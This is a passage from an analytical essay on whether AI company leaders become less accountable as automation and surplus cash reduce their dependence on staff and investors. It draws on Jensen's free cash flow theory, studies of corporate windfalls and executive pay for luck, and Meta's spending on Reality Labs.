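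Foreign aid differs from oil in that the donor can withdraw it. The political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, whom Morrison cites, argues that some African rulers lost control partly because donors became less willing to fund governments that violated human rights. With less money to hand out, the rulers couldn't keep their supporters united. An AI company that depends on new investment is more like a government funded by aid than one funded by oil.

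### Shares with and without votes

Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which could keep them interested in how the company is run after it no longer needs their work. Suppose a former engineer still holds shares worth $2 million. If the chief executive wastes 5% of the company's value on a pet project, the engineer loses $100,000. That is a much stronger reason to read the accounts than 4,000 rupiah, and the engineer earned the shares through work.

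But shares without votes don't replace the leverage that came with the job, even if they can replace the motivation. The engineer can do little about what the accounts reveal. Selling the shares doesn't take money from the company, so the remaining options are to complain in public or go to court. While employed, the engineer could have refused to work.

Even then, the leverage depends on who holds the other votes. Suppose a founder has 45 per cent, outside investors have 43 per cent, and current and former staff have 12 per cent. If the investors want to replace a director the founder supports, they lose without the staff's votes and win 55 to 45 with them. The founder therefore has a reason to listen to the staff, even if the company hardly needs their work. If the founder had 51 per cent, the staff's votes would make no difference. They would also make no difference at Anthropic on general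 shareholder matters, as long as its founders voted together.

Votes give staff leverage that, unlike their labour, doesn't weaken as AI systems improve. But staff can sell their shares, and the company can reduce their percentage by issuing new shares to others. If the staff in the example sold half of their shares to the founder, the founder would have 51 per cent.

Staff also have to vote together, and Alvarado and colleagues mention a historical reason to think this matters. The political scientist Michael Herb argues that taxpayers in medieval and early modern Europe had bargaining power because assemblies helped to collect the taxes and could negotiate for everyone. The merchants Bates and Lien describe had leverage even on their own, because they could move their goods elsewhere. Former employees scattered across several countries, each with a tiny fraction of the votes, would need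 something like an assembly, such as a trust that voted all their shares together.

Shareholders may also want different things than employees do. An engineer who would once have objected to a dangerous product may be less inclined to object if it would double the value of their shares. The OpenAI staff who forced their chief executive's return in 2023 had a planned share sale at stake. Owning part of the money can lead people to ask for more of it, as with the messages to Peruvian mayors.

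### An experiment inside companies

A study of companies would need to measure motivation and leverage separately. To test motivation, a company could randomly assign employees to receive a $5,000 bonus in either cash or non-voting shares. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group read the company's accounts, attended a meeting about them in their own time, or put their names to a critical question for the chief executive. Attending and signing involve some effort or risk, which matters because the effects in Indonesia and Peru were clearest where taking part required neither. As in Blora, half of each group could also receive a plain breakdown of how the leaders had spent the company's money.

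Researchers would need about 1,050 employees in each group, or about 4,200 across four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 76 to 81 per cent, which is roughly what Paler found. A fully automated company wouldn't have that many employees, so researchers would have to do the study before automation or combine the staff of many companies.

Leverage is harder to randomise. One employee's vote has almost no effect, so researchers would have to compare whole companies where staff held different shares of the votes that elect the board. They would also need to record how leaders responded to staff requests and objections, such as whether they disclosed a requested document, accepted an outside audit or dropped a project. The experiments in Kananga, Blora and Peru included no equivalent measures.

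Companies are introducing AI into different departments at different times, so researchers could also study leverage by tracking similar requests from departments whose work AI could already do and from departments where it couldn't yet. If staff in both kept asking as often but managers began to refuse the automated departments more, staff there would have lost leverage but kept their motivation. If staff in the automated departments stopped asking, they might have stopped caring, decided that asking was hopeless, or feared for their jobs. An anonymous survey of what they still wanted from the company's leaders would help tell these explanations apart.

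## How companies behave when cash arrives without effort

Economists have studied what companies do with large sums they did little to earn. The leaders of these companies answered to boards, shareholders and lenders and commanded no soldiers, so they resemble the head of an AI company more closely than a ruler or a mayor does. Much of this research starts from a theory about why managers listen to investors.

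### Jensen's free cash flow theory

A company can pay for a new factory out of its earnings or raise the money from investors. Investors will want to examine the plan and the managers' record, and they may refuse or demand a high return. Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers who can pay from earnings avoid this scrutiny.

The theory concerns free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors could get elsewhere at a similar risk. Suppose the cost of capital is 10 per cent, and a project that costs $100 million today will bring in $105 million in a year. The project makes a profit, but $105 million in a year is worth only $95.5 million today (105 ÷ 1.10), so shareholders would be $4.5 million better off if the company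 gave them the $100 million instead.

Managers may go ahead with the project anyway. A bigger company gives them more resources to control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates senior posts for the people below them. Competition normally punishes companies that spend badly, but Jensen thought it did so less in activities that earn large rents. Those activities also produce much of the free cash flow, so competition is less likely to stop managers from wasting it.

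Managers can pay the cash out as dividends, but they can cut dividends later. Debt commits them more firmly. Suppose a company with free cash flow of $10 billion a year borrows heavily to buy back its own shares. If interest and repayments come to $8 billion a year, managers have $2 billion left to spend as they like, and lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. In studies Jensen cites, share prices rose by 21.9 per cent over two days when companies exchanged debt for ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9 per cent when they did the reverse. Tax savings on interest may account for part of the gain.

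Jensen thought debt mattered less for fast-growing companies with many profitable projects but no free cash flow. These companies regularly have to raise money from investors, who check on them each time. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this type while they make losses or barely break even.

### Oil companies after 1973

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 per cent of the total for 200 leading companies. But people were using less oil, and new oil had become more expensive to find. The industry had more refineries and reserves than it needed, so Jensen thought it should have shrunk and paid the money out.

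Oil companies kept drilling, although estimates of their return on each dollar of exploration and development ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Investors seem to have noticed. When an oil company announced a bigger exploration budget between 1975 and 1981, its share price tended to fall, whereas other industrial companies' shares rose on news of more investment. Oil managers also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Jensen counted such purchases among the least successful of the decade and attributed this partly to bad luck.

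Takeovers stopped much of this. Jensen's *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* reports that oil and gas accounted for 26.3 per cent of American takeover activity between 1981 and 1984, about twice the industry's share of stock market value. Often the threat of a takeover was enough. Phillips and Unocal cut capital spending and bought back large blocks of shares to keep hostile bidders away. A founder with most of the votes doesn't face this threat, because nobody can buy the company without the founder's agreement.

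The oil industry is an awkward test of the theory, though. A manager who ordered new wells in 1980 may have expected prices to keep rising, and it is hard to tell an honest mistake from empire-building by looking at the accounts. A better test would look at companies that receive cash without any change in their investment opportunities.

### Eleven companies that won in court

*What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) examines 11 companies that won money in lawsuits almost unrelated to their current business. The paper selected them from 110 companies that had won or lost money in court in the 1980s. Several had sued the telephone company AT&T over products they no longer made. The median award, after tax and legal fees, was worth 22 per cent of the company's assets.

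These companies had little reason to invest. The median company's market value, including debt, was 52 per cent of the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors expected poor returns on money kept in the business. Managers acting in shareholders' interests would probably have paid out most of the award.

The median increase in dividends was zero. The median company spent slightly more than its whole award buying other businesses, and most companies also borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that, after three years, the median company was worth $31 million less than it would have been if the money had earned 10 per cent a year.

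At the median company, cash pay for the top three executives rose by 84 per cent from the years before the legal award to the years after it, and the increase took up 16 per cent of the award. Managers may deserve some reward for pursuing a case, but lawyers do most of the work of winning it.

The share buybacks are the part of the study most relevant to accountability. The companies mostly bought shares from particular large shareholders, who could have challenged the managers, rather than on the open market. Berkey Photo paid more than the market price to buy out its largest shareholder, which had been planning to raise its stake to 45 per cent. Howell, which made car parts, bought out relatives of its founder and a steel company that owned a quarter of its shares. Howell's windfall helped its chief executive, the founder's son, raise his stake from 30 to 53 per cent, which meant the other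 shareholders could no longer outvote him.

The main rival explanation is that outside money is expensive. Investors know less about a company's projects than its managers do, so they may refuse to fund good ones, and a windfall lets honest managers go ahead with them. This may have happened at Jamesbury, an equipment maker that began building a plant after its award and whose market value rose by more than the award. The explanation is less plausible for a telephone-equipment maker that bought oil wells, and a shortage of finance would not explain the executives' pay.

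The sample has only 11 companies, chosen for the unusual source of their money. They also had weak prospects, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of an AI company with many promising things to build. The three that made no significant acquisitions had all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that a company with cash in the bank attracts buyers. If so, managers who want to stay independent have a reason to spend the cash quickly, even on bad purchases.

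### Oil producers and the Gulf crisis

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 gave a larger group of companies a windfall at the same time. The price of oil rose from under $20 a barrel to over $40 within three months, then fell back below $20 by March 1991. Traders had expected the price to fall. At the end of December 1990, a contract for oil to be delivered in February 1992 cost only 30 cents a barrel more than the same contract had in July. Producers therefore had extra cash but no new reason to drill.

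Harford and Haushalter (1998), in *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow*, identified 50 American oil and gas producers whose cash holdings jumped in the last quarter of 1990. They compared how these companies used cash in 1989 and 1991, and did the same for producers without such a jump. The figures are the percentages of companies that put more money into each use:

| Use of cash | Producers with a windfall | Other producers |
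|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 62% | 39% |
| Reducing debt | 40% | 34% |
| Buying back shares | 36% | 43% |
| Dividends | 22% | 11% |

Only the difference in capital spending is statistically significant. Most of these companies were small, with median operating assets of about $17 million before the crisis.

Harford and Haushalter could also test both explanations, because the companies differed in their finances and ownership. Companies whose managers held large stakes expanded less and paid off more debt. This fits Jensen's theory, since these managers would have been wasting their own money, but they may also have wanted to protect their savings from a bankruptcy. Companies that spent more of their income on interest, and so probably found it harder to borrow, tended to keep the cash or invest it instead of buying back shares. That fits the idea that outside money is expensive. Harford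 and Haushalter concluded that both explanations were needed and that neither was clearly stronger.

Later research supports the second explanation. Almeida and Campello found that companies with limited access to finance save part of any extra cash flow while other companies don't, and the pattern held from 1971 to 2019. So a rise in spending after a windfall isn't enough to show that managers are acting against investors' interests. That depends on what they buy and whether investors would have agreed to it.

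Neither the make-up of the board nor the presence of large outside shareholders had much visible effect on how the oil producers used their cash. Directors may leave routine spending to managers and step in only for a merger or a change of chief executive. The sample includes only companies that still had the money at the end of December, so it misses any that had paid it out by then.

### Pay that rises with luck

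It is easier to tell whether leaders gain from a windfall by looking at their pay. A board that wants to reward effort has no reason to pay a chief executive more because OPEC has raised the oil price. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000), in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, a paper they published in revised form in 2001, tested whether boards do so anyway. They worked in two steps:

1. Performance due to luck = the part of a company's performance that the oil price predicts
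2. Change in pay = β × performance due to luck

The analysis also controlled for the chief executive's age and time in the job, and for lasting differences between companies. If boards ignored luck, β would be zero.

Among the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, a 1 per cent rise in shareholders' wealth went with a 0.38 per cent rise in the chief executive's pay. When the rise came from the oil price, pay still rose by 0.35 per cent. For a chief executive on $1 million, a 20 per cent gain in shareholders' wealth would therefore add about $76,000 to pay, or about $70,000 if the gain came entirely from the oil price. The same pattern appeared among 792 large companies in many industries when gains came from exchange rates or from how the rest of the industry was doing.

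Oversight by large shareholders reduced pay for luck. Each additional shareholder on the board with at least 5 per cent of the shares reduced it by 33 per cent when performance was measured by accounting profits. The reduction was 23 per cent when performance was measured by share price, though that result could be due to chance. On the accounting measure, a chief executive nine years into the job got about 35 per cent more pay for luck than a new one if the board had no large shareholder, but pay for luck didn't grow over time if it had one. Bertrand and Mullainathan also mention in a footnote that founders got more pay for luck than other chief executives, which is relevant to AI because founders still run many of the leading companies.

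In *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?* (2018), Davis and Hausman repeated the oil test with newer data on 934 executives at 78 American oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. A 10 per cent rise in the oil price raised the companies' value by 9.9 per cent and executives' pay by about 2 per cent. In a typical year, oil price changes moved an average executive's pay by about $180,000. Salaries hardly responded, but bonuses, over which boards have the most discretion, responded strongly.

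Executive pay responded about three times as strongly when oil prices were rising as when they were falling. Still, when oil dropped from nearly $100 a barrel to just over $30 between January 2014 and January 2016, the annual pay of the chief executives of 30 large producers fell by more than $500,000 on average.

The effect was also larger at companies with more insiders on the board. Davis and Hausman's *As Luck Would Have It*, a general-audience article about the research, takes this as a sign that executives push through generous pay more easily when oversight is weak. The study itself is more cautious. The difference was statistically significant in only one of its four tests, and companies with many insiders may be unusual in other ways.

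Outside job offers could also explain pay for luck. When oil is expensive, other oil companies may want to hire the same executives, and a board that wants to keep its chief executive has to match their offers. Executives in the study rarely moved to other industries, but oil companies could still bid against each other. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that companies with a large shareholder on the board would have to match outside offers too, yet these companies paid less for luck. This is a good argument, though large shareholders may join the boards of companies whose executives already have fewer offers.

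Another possibility is that companies need more from their executives in a boom, as they need more of everything else. When Davis and Hausman allowed for staff numbers and capital spending, the rise in pay for a 10 per cent oil-driven gain in company value shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 per cent. When they also allowed for a more flexible trend in pay over time, it fell to 0.3 per cent, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the effect changed. All 78 companies faced the same oil price, so the study contains only one history of booms and slumps. Davis and Hausman say they can't tell whether executives take too much or boards pay what the market requires.

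### Meta and Reality Labs

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spare cash and a chief executive who controls the shareholder vote. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company, owns only about an eighth of it, but many of his shares carry ten votes each, giving him a majority of the votes. Each dollar Meta wastes therefore costs him about 13 cents and the other shareholders 87 cents, and they can't outvote him.

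Zuckerberg has used advertising profits to pay for Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Reality Labs lost more than $70 billion between late 2020 and September 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter*. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a further loss of $4.13 billion on sales of $443 million for the third quarter of 2026, when Meta's apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion. An independent headset maker with those results would have had to persuade investors to put in about $4 billion every three months.

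Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. By the end of 2026, its total losses will probably have passed $88 billion, even excluding the last quarter of 2025. The glasses may still earn back some of this money, but Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* calls the division a "scarring" misallocation of capital.

Investors did get Meta to cut costs in 2022. The shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, and in October the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff by a fifth and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Within five months Meta had announced 21,000 job cuts and lowered its spending plans. But it kept funding the metaverse, Zuckerberg's favoured project, and its Reality Labs division lost about $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023.

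Altimeter couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, so the falling share price probably influenced him more than the letter did. It was reducing his own fortune. Meta also pays its engineers partly in shares, so they are more likely to leave when the price falls. Automation would weaken this second pressure, because a low share price does less harm to a company with few engineers to retain. Investors would then lose some of their influence, even with the same voting power.

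The next protest had less effect. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 after it warned of much higher costs for AI infrastructure and staff, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Meta went ahead with the spending, and a year later its capital spending had nearly doubled, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Meta (2026) announced an operating profit of $13.0 billion for the third quarter, down 37 per cent from a year earlier. Profit would have risen without a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states.

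Meta's capital spending in the quarter was $34.9 billion, more than the $32.8 billion its operations brought in. Its free cash flow in the accounting sense, cash from operations minus capital spending, was therefore about −$2.1 billion. Jensen's definition depends on whether the spending is worthwhile. If Meta's new data centres earn more than their cost of capital, Meta has no free cash flow in his sense either. If they don't, part of the $34.9 billion was free cash flow that Meta has already spent. It will take years to find out, which is one reason investors find it hard to object in time.

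A company that keeps spending more than it takes in will eventually need lenders or new shareholders, and Jensen would expect them to question its spending. Until then, Meta can spend without having to persuade new investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic must. In the same quarter, it launched what Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, and it could pay for most of the work with advertising revenue.

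### How far this applies to AI companies

If AI companies generate large free cash flow, these studies give good reason to expect them to spend some of it on poor acquisitions and higher executive pay, especially where nobody with a large stake is watching. But many cash-rich companies do return cash to shareholders. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) notes that mature companies that distribute cash make up most of the value of public stock markets.

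The buybacks at Berkey Photo and Howell come closest to what writers about AI fear, because the money helped managers remove people who could have checked them. Still, the managers gained security only within their own companies. None of these studies shows a leader using a windfall to seek power over a society, but the researchers didn't look for this. They recorded acquisitions, debts and pay, not lobbying, political donations or newspaper purchases.

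The studies also evaluate managers by what they do for shareholders. Jensen would consider a leader who paid out every spare dollar exemplary, even if staff and the public had little say in what the company built. An AI company that spent $1 billion on safety research with no commercial return would be wasting money by the same standard. Debt could make matters worse, because a company with $8 billion of payments due may be less willing to delay a product its engineers think is dangerous.

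All these companies still needed their staff, so the studies can show what spare cash does, but not what happens when it is combined with automation. Drago and Laine describe that combined case.

### What to measure in AI companies

A good test would use gains that an AI company's leaders did nothing to bring about. Researchers could use the rental price of computing as they used the oil price. A sudden fall would save money for companies that rent by the month but not for those with fixed long-term contracts, and researchers could compare what the two groups did next. A court order that takes a competitor's product off the market would work similarly, but unlike the lawsuit awards, it would also give the company a reason to invest more.

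Researchers would learn more from changes in control than from pay alone, because a founder with shares worth billions hardly notices a bonus. These changes include buybacks from critical shareholders, new classes of shares, and directors leaving after a disagreement. Researchers could also read the terms that new investors get. If investors could demand a board seat or a veto when companies were short of money, and companies stopped granting these once they could fund themselves, that would be direct evidence for Jensen's link between cash and scrutiny. For companies controlled by a trust or a foundation, researchers should also record who chooses the trustees and whether the company's leaders influenced the choice.

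To separate the effects of money from those of automation, researchers would need to know how much of each company's work AI does and how much income the company would lose if its staff left. They could then compare cash-rich companies that still depend on their engineers, such as Nvidia, with small companies that have automated most of their work but must keep raising money from investors. If leaders became harder to challenge only in the small automated companies, the staff's loss of leverage would be a more likely cause than easy money.

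Only a few companies develop the most capable AI, so one unusual founder could distort the results. Researchers could add software companies that have automated much of their work, and follow each company before and after it stops raising money. They should also track lobbying and political donations over the same years. If political spending jumped soon after a windfall at companies whose legal and regulatory situation hadn't changed, that would be the first evidence from this field that spare cash leads company leaders to seek influence outside their companies.
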